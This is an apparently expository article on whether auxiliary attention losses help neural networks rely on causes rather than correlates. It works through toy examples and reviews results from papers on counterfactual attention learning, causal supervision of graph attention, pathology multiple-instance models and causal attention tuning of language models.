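Causes come before their effects. If a recording shows that the dashboard light comes on after the driver brakes, the light cannot have caused the braking. Timing is even more useful in forecasting, where every input precedes the predicted event and so cannot be its effect.

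An input can come before an outcome without causing it. Suppose two cars approach a traffic light that the model's input leaves out. The light is red half the time. The first driver brakes exactly when it is red, while the second driver reacts faster but gets it wrong 5% of the time in either direction. The second car's behaviour then predicts the first car's with 95% accuracy and always comes earlier. A world with no traffic light, in which the first driver copies the second car 95% of the time, would produce the same records in the same order. Intervening on the second car would affect the first car only in the world where the first driver copies it. More generally, Verma and Pearl described how a hidden common cause can replace a causal arrow when the data seem to require one that points backwards in time.

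Recording the traffic light's colour solves the problem if the recording is accurate, because the second car then adds no information and a well-fitted model gives it no influence. But if a camera identifies the colour correctly only 90% of the time, the camera reading and the second car relate to the first car's braking exactly as C and S relate to Y. The best predictor again relies more on the second car.

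*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (Wang, Wang and Huang, 2026) proves that time order can be enough to identify direct causes. The theorem applies to a set of quantities measured at regular intervals and a model that predicts their next values from past ones. Under four assumptions, a past value is a direct cause of a next value exactly when small changes in it alter the predicted distribution of that next value, on average over the data. The assumptions are that hidden variables create no false dependence between a quantity and its non-causes, no cause acts within a single time step, the model looks back far enough to include every cause, and faithfulness holds.

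The assumption about hidden variables rules out the unseen traffic light. In simulations, the transformers learned more false links as the number of hidden variables increased. Effects within a time step caused similar errors, which could matter for cars that react to each other faster than the recording interval. The theorem also limits how much an attention loss can help. When its assumptions hold, a model that has learned to forecast perfectly already responds only to the direct causes, so an added loss could help only by reducing the data needed to reach that result. A loss that uses the same records also cannot correct the errors that arise when hidden common causes violate the assumptions.

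### Inputs that are exact copies in training

In the two-input example, C and S disagree in 14% of cases. With enough records, these cases determine how much the best predictor relies on each input, but not how much each input influences the outcome in the real world. If S is an exact copy of C throughout training, the data cannot determine either one.

Suppose the label agrees with both copies 90% of the time, and a model computes the log-odds as w_C C + w_S S, with C and S each encoded as ±1. Any coefficients that add up to 2.20 fit equally well. Gradient descent that starts with both coefficients at zero sets each to 1.10. If an engineer encodes S as ±2 instead, the same procedure produces a model in which C contributes 0.44 and S contributes 1.76, so S has more influence only because of its units.

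The same ambiguity arises in an attention layer. If the copies have identical value vectors, every way of dividing the attention between them gives the same output. An auxiliary loss of any size can then move all the attention to one copy without reducing training accuracy. This shift would look like success, and no held-out test with the same copies could show whether the attention had moved to the wrong one.

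*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit, so a network could read either the shape or the hue. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits, the same rate as hue-based labels.

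They also proved a lower limit on the error of any method that learns only from observations. Among the models that fit the records perfectly, some pair disagrees most often about interventions. For at least one model that could be true, the method's expected error rate is at least half that pair's rate of disagreement. When C and S are exact copies in the records, "Y follows C" and "Y follows S" disagree whenever an intervention makes the inputs differ, so any method's expected error rate in those cases is at least half if the less favorable of the two is true. More records of the same kind do not help, because they never contain the missing combinations of inputs. The proof deals with yes/no variables and noise-free mechanisms, and the limit holds even when the method is given the graph of which variables feed into which.

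### What can break the tie

In the two-input example, ten interventions can identify the cause with a low error rate, which no amount of observational data can do. One rule is to set S to +1 ten times and conclude that S is the cause if Y is +1 at least eight times. This rule is wrong 5.5% of the time in the forward world and 1.2% of the time in the reversed world.

To narrow down many candidate models, Khanzadeh and colleagues pick an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, discard those that the outcome contradicts, and repeat until no permitted intervention separates the rest. The remaining candidates then agree with the true system on all permitted interventions, provided that the true system was among the original candidates. The researchers needed an average of 13.6 edits per picture to find out what their digit classifiers used. The guarantees could fail without warning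 when a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, though twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of these failures.

The researchers used these edits to measure model influence, which only required running the network on each new picture. Teaching a network about real-world influence also requires knowing the right label for each edited picture. Methods that change inputs during training therefore depend on where the new labels come from.

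Data from several environments can replace deliberate interventions if the mechanisms stay the same while other conditions change. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proved that one base dataset and two sufficiently different additional environments identify the whole causal graph, whatever its size, if the noise is Gaussian and changes in scale between environments. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, removed the Gaussian requirement. Both theorems require faithfulness, no hidden common causes, and smooth equations that, if known, could be solved for the noise. The later theorem also requires the noise in every variable to change in at least two environments. Recordings from three cities that differed only in how the second driver behaves would not qualify. Montagna and Locatello report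 that such failures can be detected from the data, but they tested their method only on synthetic data.

For causes that a network must first extract, *Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that the number of environments needed in one class of models grows only with the logarithm of the number of hidden factors. This holds even if nobody knows which factors changed in which environment, but someone must still know which environment each case belongs to. *ZIN* (2022) tries to infer this from additional information about each case.

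Restricting the mechanisms can make a single dataset sufficient to identify the cause. The best-known restriction is additive noise, where the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. Let X be uniform between 0 and 10, and let Y be X plus noise that is uniform between −1 and 1. The noise has the same spread for every X, but the spread of X changes with Y. If Y is 5, X lies between 4 and 6, but if Y is 10.5, X must lie between 9.5 and 10. Only X → Y therefore fits the restriction. The method fails for linear relations with Gaussian noise, which have the same form in both directions, and in the two-input example, where each link flips a value with the same probability in either direction. *TTCD* (2026) applies the additive-noise restriction to time series, again together with faithfulness.

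Causal labels supply the answer directly. A label that marks C as the cause and S as a correlate rules out every world but the forward one, though it is only as reliable as the labeller's knowledge. The label can also be a complete causal model, as Willig, Zečević and colleagues showed in *The Causal Loss: Driving Correlation to Imply Causation* (2021). Their loss scores a network's predictions with a second model that estimates probabilities under interventions. They trained this second model on samples from a known set of causal equations, 100,000 drawn without interventions and another 100,000 for each variable they intervened on. The causal information came from those equations, and the loss transferred it to the network. If the equations had a causal direction wrong, the loss would transfer that error too.

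## Losses that compare learned attention with random attention

Some auxiliary losses use only the ordinary training data. They train the network to give better answers with its own attention weights than with random or uniform ones. Researchers call these substitute weights counterfactual attention because they show what the network would have predicted if it had attended differently.

Rao, Chen and colleagues proposed such a loss for image recognition in *Counterfactual Attention Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Categorization and Re-identification* (2021). They worried that if most training pictures of a bird species have sky in the background, the network may learn to attend to the sky. They called the sky a "biased clue" and expected their loss to reduce the influence of such clues. Other researchers have since adapted the loss to graphs, faces and tissue slides.

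### How Counterfactual Attention Learning works

The network first turns a picture into a grid of features, X. An attention module computes 32 maps from these features, and each map assigns every position a number that is zero or higher. Unlike softmax weights, the numbers in a map need not sum to one. For each map, the network multiplies the features by the map and averages over all positions. It joins the 32 averages, rescales them and passes them to a classifier, which scores each species.

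Each training step adds a second run to this procedure:

1. Run the network with its own attention maps, A, and record the class scores.
2. Keep the features X, replace A with substitute maps Ā, and compute the class scores again.
3. Subtract the second set of scores from the first.
4. Treat the difference as if it were an ordinary set of class scores, and apply cross-entropy, the version of log loss for several classes.

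In symbols, with y as the true class and γ as the distribution from which the substitutes come:

$$Y_{\text{effect}} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar A \sim \gamma}\big[\,Y(A, X) - Y(do(A=\bar A), X)\,\big], \qquad L = L_{\text{ce}}(Y_{\text{effect}},\, y) + L_{\text{others}}$$

L_others is the original training loss. In practice, one random Ā per picture replaces the average. The second run repeats only the final steps of the computation, which take little compute, and is needed only during training.

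Subtracting scores amounts to dividing probabilities. Suppose the network chooses between three species, and the picture shows the first. It gives them probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% under Ā, and 60%, 20% and 20% under A. The ratios are 3, 0.5 and 0.5, so the first species gets 3/4 of the total, and the added loss is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. The loss is low when attention raises the probability of the right species by a larger factor than that of any other.

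Rao and colleagues tried four kinds of Ā. In the earlier traffic example, the weights were 67% for the second car, 24% for the pedestrian and 9% for the van. Uniform attention would give each 33%. Reversed attention subtracts each weight from the largest, which gives 0, 43 and 58. The table shows accuracy in percent on three standard datasets, one each for birds (CUB, with 200 species), cars and aircraft.

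| Substitute Ā | How it is made | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | | 89.3 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Random | A random number between 0 and 2 at each position | 90.6 | 95.5 | 94.2 |
| Uniform | The average of the real map at each position | 90.2 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| Reversed | The largest real value minus the value at each position | 89.2 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| Shuffled | The maps of another picture in the same batch | 90.4 | 94.3 | 94.5 |

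Reversed attention did not help on birds and lowered accuracy on aircraft. Rao and colleagues suspect that reversed attention is too easy to beat. If the network already gives the right species a tiny probability under Ā, the ratio is large from the start, and the loss leaves little to improve.

### What the subtraction measures

The second run is an intervention in the strict sense. Rao and colleagues draw a causal graph with three nodes: the features, the attention maps and the network's prediction. Setting A to Ā removes the arrow from the features to the attention maps and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Because the network is a program, anyone can perform this intervention and observe the result. The loss therefore measures the effect of attention on the output exactly, without assuming anything about hidden causes or faithfulness. A single random Ā gives a noisy estimate of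 the average effect, but more draws can make it as precise as needed.

This effect is measured relative to Ā, so the same attention can have a large effect compared with reversed attention and a small one compared with uniform attention. It is also the effect of the whole pattern of weights, unlike model influence, which concerns a single input.

The graph includes neither the bird nor the sky, and the true label enters the calculation only as a recorded value in the cross-entropy. The intervention therefore shows how attention affects the prediction, but not whether the prediction is right because of the bird or the sky, which is a question about the recorded data.

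### Accuracy and overlap on images

The gain on birds from 89.3% to 90.6% is about 75 of the 5,794 test pictures. Rao and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs, but accuracy also rose in other settings. With one attention map instead of 32, it rose from 85.9% to 88.2% on birds, from 92.1% to 94.2% on cars and from 91.5% to 92.9% on aircraft. They also tested re-identification, finding the same person or vehicle in pictures from different cameras. On the hardest of three person datasets, the mean average precision of their stronger baseline, a score for ranked search results, rose from 59.3 to 64.0.

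To find out where the network attended, the paper compares a rectangle around the positions with high attention with a box that people had drawn around the bird. The overlap (the area the two rectangles share, divided by the total area they cover) rose from 54.2% to 67.4%. Three simpler ways of regularising attention (randomly dropping parts of the maps, spreading the attention more evenly and normalising the maps) all reduced both overlap and accuracy.

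The overlap may have increased because attention moved off the background or because it spread over more of the bird. A rectangle that contains only the bird's head, with no background, would score 25% if it covered a quarter of the box. A rectangle that contains the whole bird and three times as much background would also score 25%. Rao and colleagues show examples of both changes, but the average overlap does not distinguish between them.

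### Graph networks and faces

Wang and colleagues adapted the loss to graph attention networks, where a node gathers information from its neighbours, and named it Causal Supervision for Attention (CSA). They compute the difference inside the network instead of at its output. At each chosen layer, a small additional classifier predicts the node's class twice, once from features gathered with the learned attention and once from features gathered with the substitute. They then add the cross-entropy on the difference between these predictions to the main loss, multiplied by a coefficient λ for that layer. In their experiments, they applied CSA only to the first layer.

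They define the effect of attention by comparing it with equal weights for all neighbours, but argue that training can use a different comparison and that a stronger baseline may work better. Scheme I draws random weights. Scheme II makes each node attend only to itself. Scheme III uses the network's own earlier attention, for example from the previous update, so the network has to keep improving on itself. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a standard graph attention network, with standard deviations over ten random data splits.

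| Substitute | Texas | Cornell | Cora | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 55.2 ± 5.7 | 61.9 ± 6.1 | 86.2 ± 0.8 | 71.0 ± 0.1 |
| Scheme I: random | 56.2 ± 5.3 | 62.8 ± 6.3 | 86.2 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 0.1 |
| Scheme II: only itself | 58.2 ± 4.8 | 64.3 ± 5.2 | 86.9 ± 0.6 | 71.1 ± 0.1 |
| Scheme III: earlier attention | 58.0 ± 5.3 | 63.6 ± 6.0 | 87.9 ± 0.9 | 71.2 ± 0.2 |
| Equal weights | 55.8 ± 5.1 | 62.0 ± 5.2 | not reported | 71.0 ± 0.1 |

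Most gains are small, and the largest come from the smallest datasets. Texas has 183 nodes, about 37 of them in the test set, so a gain of three percentage points means roughly one more node classified correctly. The advantage on Cora is clearer, but when Wang and colleagues added scheme II to UniMP, a stronger network, accuracy on Cora fell from 86.9% to 85.6%. Using equal weights as the substitute, which matches their own definition of the effect, made almost no difference.

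The results on Texas also show that learned attention can be better than the substitute and still give poor accuracy. A plain network that ignores the neighbours reaches 81.3%, about 23 points more than the best version with the added loss. Most links in this graph connect nodes of different classes, and the loss did not come close to making the network disregard those links.

Wang and colleagues also replaced up to 40% of the node features or links with random ones. Accuracy fell less in networks trained with the added loss, and their advantage grew with the amount of noise. This resistance to noise does not imply resistance to a correlate, which carries information about the label that random noise lacks.

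Rašajski, Makantasis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Supervision of Attention for Affective Behaviour Analysis*, used CSA to recognise emotions from faces in video. Their network estimates how pleasant and how intense an emotion is, names the expression and detects facial muscle movements. A frozen, pretrained network describes each region of the face, and an attention layer combines these descriptions. The substitute attention weights are produced by passing random numbers through a softmax. Rašajski and colleagues hoped the loss would direct attention to regions that reveal emotion in everyone, and away from identity, pose and lighting.

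Rašajski and colleagues report the sum of three task scores, averaged over five divisions of the data, with 95% confidence intervals. Adding the loss raised this sum from 0.862 ± 0.097 to 0.904 ± 0.104 with one pretrained network and from 1.127 ± 0.158 to 1.156 ± 0.100 with another. The intervals mostly overlap in both cases. Comparing the results with and without the loss on each division might show a clearer difference, since both versions used the same five divisions, but the researchers give only the averages for this comparison. They also always combined the loss with another change to the attention layer, and did not measure whether attention moved away from identity or lighting.

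### The loss in the two-input example

The two-input example can test whether the loss removes biased clues, because there we know that C causes the label and that S, the better predictor, is only a correlate. The attention layer described earlier computes the log-odds of Y = +1 as 5.14 (a_C C + a_S S), where the two weights sum to one. Uniform attention sets both weights to one half. Subtracting its output gives

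$$5.14\,(a_C C + a_S S) - 5.14\,\frac{C+S}{2} = 5.14\left(a_S - \tfrac12\right)(S - C)$$

If C and S agree, S − C is zero, so the difference is zero wherever the network attends. Attention affects the added loss only in the 14% of cases where they disagree. S is right in 68% of those cases (9.5% of all cases, compared with 4.5% for C). The loss can therefore fall below its value for uniform attention only if the weight on S exceeds one half.

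| Weight on S | Weight on C | Prediction loss | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 43% | 0.119 | 0.684 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.128 | 0.693 |
| 43% | 57% | 0.156 | 0.721 |
| 0% | 100% | 0.520 | 1.085 |

The added loss is 0.565 higher than the prediction loss, whatever the attention weights. When the inputs disagree, uniform attention gives log-odds of zero, so subtracting its output changes nothing and the two losses are equal. The whole difference comes from examples where the inputs agree, and there neither loss depends on the weights. In this model, adding the loss therefore has the same effect on attention as multiplying the prediction loss by a larger number. The best weights remain 57% and 43%, and the layer's prediction still follows the correlate when the inputs disagree. The near-zero gains from uniform attention in the graph experiments are consistent with this result. However, real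 networks are not linear, and uniform attention did help in the image experiments.

Comparing learned attention with random attention makes the network rely even more on the correlate, S. If the random weight on S, ā_S, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the difference is 5.14 (a_S − ā_S)(S − C), which is still zero when the inputs agree. The average added loss is lowest when the network puts about 68% of its attention on S. Combined with the prediction loss, it raises that share above the 57% that ordinary training would produce.

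Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that their loss has the same goal as the main task. But if the main task favours the correlate, their loss does too. The same records could also come from the reversed world, where S is the cause, and there the loss would favour the right input.

### Learned substitutes

A random substitute may be easy to beat, so some researchers train the substitute as well. *Learning Counterfactually Decoupled Attention for Open-World Model Attribution* (2025) does this for networks that identify which image generator produced a picture. It applies the same cross-entropy to the difference between the outputs of two learned attention maps. One map is supposed to find the traces that a generator leaves, and the other the biases of the source images.

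The loss alone cannot ensure this division. In the two-input example with a learned substitute, the prediction loss and the added loss both reach their minimum when the network's own attention gives C 43% and the substitute gives it 50%. The substitute gives C more attention because C is the weaker predictor. Anyone who interpreted the substitute as a map of biases would mistake the cause for the bias.

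Researchers in digital pathology have tried both random and learned substitutes for a model's attention. They cut the image of a tissue slide into thousands of patches and train a network to predict a diagnosis for the whole slide. Attention determines how much each patch contributes, and pathologists may read the weights as a map of suspicious tissue. *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) introduced CIA-MIL, which adds a causal attention loss. It was about as accurate as strong existing methods. Deleting the patches with the most attention reduced CIA-MIL's confidence more than it reduced that of ABMIL, the standard attention network for this task. The loss may therefore have made the attention weights better reflect each patch's influence on the prediction, although a patch with a large influence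 may still only be correlated with the diagnosis.

Later the same year, the researchers replaced the random weights with learned ones in *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026). A second attention module computes the substitute, and the training loss has three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{ce}}\big(F(u) - F(u^{\text{cf}}),\, y\big) + \lambda\, D(u, u^{\text{cf}})$$

Here u and u^cf are the attention scores of the two modules before the softmax, F gives the resulting class scores, and L_cls is the ordinary classification loss. The second term pushes the two predictions apart, and the third penalises the distance D between the two sets of attention scores. Training searches for a small change in attention that makes a large difference to the diagnosis.

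The researchers first used artificial "bags" of handwritten digits, in which they knew which digits support or contradict the label. In one task, the label depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. They scored how well attention ranked the digits, on a scale up to 100. ABMIL and CAR-MIL both scored 86.8 for supporting digits. ABMIL averaged 53.1 across supporting and contradicting digits, and CAR-MIL averaged 89.7. This comparison is uneven because CAR-MIL has a second map for contradicting digits, whereas the researchers had to use ABMIL's only map in reverse. On a harder task, where the label depends on pairs of consecutive digits, the score for supporting digits rose from 76.9 with ABMIL to 85.7 with CAR-MIL.

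The table compares the three methods on tissue slides. The LUAD task is to predict a gene mutation in lung cancer, and the BRACS task is to sort breast tissue into seven classes. CAMELYON16 contains slides of lymph nodes in which experts have outlined the tumours, so its column can show how well attention ranks tumour patches above others. CAR-MIL appears twice, once for each of two ways of measuring the distance D.

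| Method | LUAD, area under the curve | BRACS, balanced accuracy | CAMELYON16, attention on tumour patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 74.0 ± 4.3 | 38.2 ± 4.1 | 93.2 ± 1.2 |
| CIA-MIL (random substitute) | 77.5 ± 2.5 | 37.6 ± 2.1 | 92.9 ± 1.5 |
| CAR-MIL, absolute distance | 76.4 ± 4.9 | 40.8 ± 2.5 | 94.8 ± 1.0 |
| CAR-MIL, cosine distance | 78.1 ± 4.1 | 43.1 ± 2.0 | 91.7 ± 0.6 |

The version that predicted best on LUAD and BRACS placed attention worst on CAMELYON16, so accuracy and the placement of attention need not improve together. In the researchers' significance tests, no other attention-based method was significantly better than CAR-MIL on any dataset, but this does not mean that CAR-MIL was significantly better than the others.

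### Lowering the loss without changing the attention

The added loss depends only on the difference between two outputs, so its gradient lowers the correct class's score under Ā exactly as strongly as it raises that score under A. In the example with three species, suppose the attention stays the same and the network's own prediction stays at 60%, 20% and 20%, while its prediction under Ā worsens from 20%, 40% and 40% to 5%, 47.5% and 47.5%. The added loss still falls from 0.29 to 0.07.

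Training cannot change a random Ā, but it can change the features and the classifier, which both runs share. Suppose there are two species, and a bird's head and tail each identify it with certainty. The network puts 60% of its attention on the head and 40% on the tail, and at first each contributes log-odds of 2 for the right species. The output is 2 under both learned and uniform attention, so the difference is 0 and the added loss is 0.693. Training could then change the classifier so that the head contributes 10 for the right species and the tail contributes 10 against it. The output under learned attention is still 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, but the output under uniform attention is 0, so the added loss falls to 0.127. The attention has not changed, but the network is worse because it now predicts the wrong species whenever the bird's head is hidden.

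Rao and colleagues intended to penalise predictions under wrong attention, which they argue forces the classifier to rely on the main clues instead of the biased ones. That would follow if predictions under Ā relied mostly on biased clues. But random and uniform maps cover the bird as well as the sky, so the penalty applies to both. Rao and colleagues report accuracy only under the learned attention, so their results do not show how much of the fall in the loss came from worse predictions under Ā.

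The problem is easier to see when the network predicts a number, such as the pleasantness of an emotion. Rašajski and colleagues train the network's output to match the true value, and also train the difference between that output and the output under random attention to match the same value. Both can match only if the output under random attention is zero. Once the network predicts correctly, the squared-error part of the added loss therefore just penalizes any nonzero output under random attention.

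### Why attention can still improve

For a linear classifier, Chraki and colleagues derive in the CAR-MIL paper how the score F of a class changes when the attention score u_j of one patch rises:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_j} = a_j\,(s_j - \mu)$$

Here a_j is the patch's attention weight, s_j is the class score that the patch would produce alone, and μ is the attention-weighted average of these scores. A loss that raises the correct class's score therefore moves attention toward patches whose scores for that class are above μ.

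Suppose a network attends equally to the bird and the background in a picture, and only two species are possible. The bird alone would give the right species log-odds of 4 and the background alone would give it 1, so the network outputs their average, 2.5. This already gives the right species a probability of 92%, so the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the output has a size of only 0.08. The added loss uses the difference between this output and the output under uniform attention, which is also 2.5. The difference is therefore zero, and the gradient of the added loss has a size of 0.5, so it moves attention towards the bird more than six times as strongly. This can help a real network, which may stop learning before it reaches the best weights. If the background provided the 4 and the bird the 1, the added loss would move attention towards the background just as strongly.

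The bird experiments cover 200 species, many of which live in similar places, so the bird itself probably predicts the species much better than the background does. The loss could therefore improve attention in these experiments without distinguishing causes from correlates.

In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 20 networks on Waterbirds at each of several levels of correlation between bird and background. When half of the birds appeared in front of the matching background, which made the background useless as a clue, the networks' attribution maps matched the outline of the bird with a score of 0.72. When every bird appeared in front of the matching background, the score fell to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%. These are attribution maps of networks with ordinary training, not attention weights,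 but they show how much the usefulness of the background can affect which parts of an image a network uses.

A test of the claim about biased clues would have to change the backgrounds. The Waterbirds dataset contains birds cut out of CUB, the dataset that Rao and colleagues used, and pasted onto other scenes. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) trains networks on the original CUB pictures and tests them on both CUB and Waterbirds. Rao and colleagues tested only on the original pictures. Their count for one species, the ringed kingfisher, shows uneven backgrounds in both the training and test pictures, so a network that relied on the background could still benefit from it in their test.

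## Losses that push attention onto inputs labelled as causes

Causal labels add information about causes that comparing learned attention with random attention does not. A person, a simulator or another model marks the inputs that matter, and an auxiliary loss raises the attention weights on those inputs.

Causal Attention Tuning (*CAT*; Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the fine-tuning of language models, which means training an existing model further on a particular task.

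### From handwritten examples to a token matrix

Labelling every word by hand would be expensive, so Han and colleagues use a second language model, ChatGLM-4-air. They prompt it with a handwritten task description and worked example, along with a question and its answer from the training set. The model returns a list that pairs words in the text with the earlier words they depend on. In one handwritten example, William has 2 bottle caps and buys 41 more, and the list pairs the answer, 43, with "2 bottle caps" and "41 more".

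A program then converts the list into a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for every token. An entry is 1 if the row's token depends on the column's token. Because a language model predicts each token from the position before it, the program moves every row up by one. The row for "43" then applies to the position where the model predicts "43".

The "causal" labels mark the words that someone would use to work out the answer, even if those words don't describe causes in the world. In the handwritten example for multiple-choice science questions, the words labelled as causes of the answer include all four options, three of which are wrong.

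### The loss for one row

Training averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. In each row that has labels, it compares the average weight of the labelled tokens with the average weight of the rest:

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \gamma \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\; \alpha - \frac{\bar a_i^{\,\text{labelled}}}{\bar a_i^{\,\text{rest}}}\right)$$

L_next is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. The added term is a hinge loss, which is positive when the ratio between the two averages is below the target α and zero otherwise.

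Suppose a model predicts an answer from ten earlier tokens, two of which are labelled as causes. Language models often put much of their attention on a token with little meaning, commonly the first one, called an attention sink. The table shows one attention row before and after a change that satisfies the loss for α = 0.3.

| Tokens | Attention on each, before | Attention on each, after |
|---|---|---|
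| First token (sink) | 70% | 67% |
| Two labelled causes | 2% | 3.5% |
| Two correlates | 6% | 6% |
| Five other tokens | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Before the change, the labelled tokens average 2% of the attention and the other eight average 12%, so the ratio is 0.17 and the loss is 0.13. Moving three percentage points from the first token to the causes raises the ratio to 0.30 and reduces the loss to zero. Each correlate still gets nearly twice as much attention as each cause. The loss treats correlates like any other unlabelled tokens, and the sink raises the average for those tokens well above what a correlate receives.

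Han and colleagues set α between 0.05 and 0.35 in almost all their experiments, and at 0.6 in one. Raising α improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. They attribute the drop to a conflict with the attention patterns the model had learned before fine-tuning. They also divide γ by 2.72 after each pass through the training data. By the sixth pass, γ is below 1% of its initial value, so the loss acts mainly early in training.

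### The Spurious Token Game

To test the method, Han and colleagues built the Spurious Token Game. A model reads eight attributes of an imaginary person and predicts whether the risk of lung cancer is high or low. Three of the attributes determine the answer:

$$\text{score} = 1.2 \times \text{smoking} + 0.7 \times \text{weight} - \text{exercise}$$

The risk is high if the score is at least 7.2. Someone with 2 for smoking, 1 for weight and 5 for exercise scores −1.9 and has a low risk. Three further attributes are correlates. In the training data, the number for yellow fingers is 1.5 times the number for smoking, clothing size equals weight, and hormones are half of exercise, all rounded down. The last two attributes, room size and "certain gene", are random. The shifted test draws all eight numbers independently, so the correlates no longer help predict the risk.

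In training, clothing size is an exact copy of weight, and the number for smoking can always be worked out from the number for yellow fingers. As with the exact copies discussed earlier, the records cannot show which member of each pair matters. Only the third pair differs slightly, because rounding loses information, so a hormone value of 2 could mean an exercise value of 4 or 5.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in percent. Han and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

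| Training cases | Ordinary test, without the loss | Ordinary test, with the loss | Shifted test, without the loss | Shifted test, with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 86.25 | 89.0 |
| 800 | 93.25 | 93.5 | 64.5 | 90.5 |
| 1,600 | 96.0 | 96.75 | 88.25 | 89.25 |

The 26-point gain with 800 training cases is large mainly because the model without the loss did so badly there. With half or twice as much data, that model scored above 86% on the shifted test. Each test has 400 cases, so the loss added 11 correct answers in the first row, 104 in the second and 4 in the third. Han and colleagues take the dip as evidence that correlates make training unstable. This is plausible because the data don't determine which copy the model uses, so small differences between runs could. But they trained each version with only one random seed, so the dip could also be one unlucky run, and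 another seed might move it to a different row.

Results for other models strengthen the evidence for the benefit. Across three models, two fine-tuning methods and a harder version of the game, the loss raised accuracy on the shifted test in 18 of 20 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other two. The average gain was 7.6 points on the shifted test (5.3 without the two largest gains) and 4.0 points on the ordinary test. Accuracy fell only once, from 93.25% to 90.5%, for Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA on the ordinary test with 800 cases.

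At least one model still depended on the correlates after training with the loss. TinyLlama-1.1B, fully fine-tuned on 1,600 cases, improved from 65.25% to 77% on the shifted test, well below its 95.75% on the ordinary one. If it had computed the answer from the three causes alone, breaking their link with the correlates should have made little difference to its score.

Han and colleagues searched for the best α in the easier version of the game, for which they list training and test sets but no validation set. If they chose α using test results, the reported gains are somewhat too high.

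### Where the labels in the game came from

A language model with general knowledge would be a risky labeller for this game, because correct labels require knowledge of the rule that generated the data. The model would probably mark smoking as a cause of cancer and clothing size as irrelevant, as the rule requires. But it might also mark "certain gene" and "hormones" as causes, since both are plausible causes of cancer in reality, though they have no effect in the game.

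Han and colleagues do not state who or what labelled the game. Their appendix gives labelling instructions for four ordinary datasets but not for the game. In the later *C2DLM* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers use a language model to label tasks "without explicit causal structure", and they count the game among the tasks that have one. This suggests that the game's labels came from its rule. If so, the game tests whether a model can learn from correct causal labels, not whether an automatic labeller can find the causes.

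### Results on ordinary tasks

Han and colleagues also tested arithmetic problems and science questions, this time with labels from ChatGLM-4-air. The average gain was 1.56 percentage points over 35 comparisons. They trained some models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on other arithmetic datasets. Three scores fell:

- TinyLlama with LoRA fell from 8.87% to 8.64% on GSM8K.
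- After training on GSM8K, the same model fell from 21.31% to 20.82% on another set, MAWPS.
- Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA, also trained on GSM8K, fell from 70.52% to 68.58% on ASDiv.

The largest gain was on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, where TinyLlama with LoRA rose from 14.14% to 21.17%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model probably failed to produce usable answers in many cases, and the improvement is weak evidence of better reasoning. The other gains are mostly between zero and three points, again with one seed. These tests do not break the link between any known correlate and the answer, so the gains also do not show that the loss made the model rely less on such a correlate.

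Replacing ChatGLM-4-air with the more capable GPT-4o as the labeller raised average accuracy on MAWPS in three of five settings and lowered it in the other two, with a maximum difference of 1.65 points. The cost of labelling a million tokens rose from about $0.14 to $18. One cannot tell whether the models are robust to bad labels or both labellers did equally well without knowing how often the two sets of labels disagreed.

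### Weighting attention by value vectors

C²DLM applies a similar loss to a diffusion language model, which starts with masked positions and fills them in gradually instead of writing from left to right. Every position can attend to every other, so the model can attend to effects when filling in their cause. The loss therefore also discourages some links. In the loss's matrix, 1 marks a link from a cause to its effect, 0 marks text without a causal role, and −1 marks a link in the wrong direction or from the wrong step of a solution.

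The second change is in how the loss measures attention. An attention sink has a large weight but usually a short value vector, so it adds little to the layer's output. C²DLM multiplies each weight by the length of a value vector before comparing averages. In the earlier row, suppose the first token's value vector is a tenth as long as the others, which have length 1. The first token then counts as 7% instead of 70%, the average of the unlabelled tokens falls from 12% to 4.1%, and the ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.48. (The printed formula uses the value vector of the position that gathers information, which would scale all the weights in a head's row equally. The researchers' explanation makes sense only for the vector of the position that receives attention.)

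The targets are also much higher than in Causal Attention Tuning. Labelled tokens must get at least three times the weighted attention of neutral ones on most tasks, and five times in the Spurious Token Game. For forbidden links, the loss adds the square of the weighted attention, multiplied by 10 or 100. Squaring penalizes one strong forbidden link more than several weak ones with the same total.

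The table shows accuracy in the game, in percent. Han and colleagues compared C²DLM with ordinary fine-tuning of the same diffusion model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct.

| Training set | Ordinary test, without the loss | Ordinary test, with the loss | Shifted test, without the loss | Shifted test, with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 cases | 86.5 | 88.0 | 81.25 | 88.5 |
| 800 cases | 85.75 | 93.0 | 83.0 | 95.0 |
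| 1,600 cases | 88.25 | 93.5 | 83.25 | 92.25 |
| Harder version, 3,000 cases | 24.8 | 35.2 | 25.6 | 32.4 |

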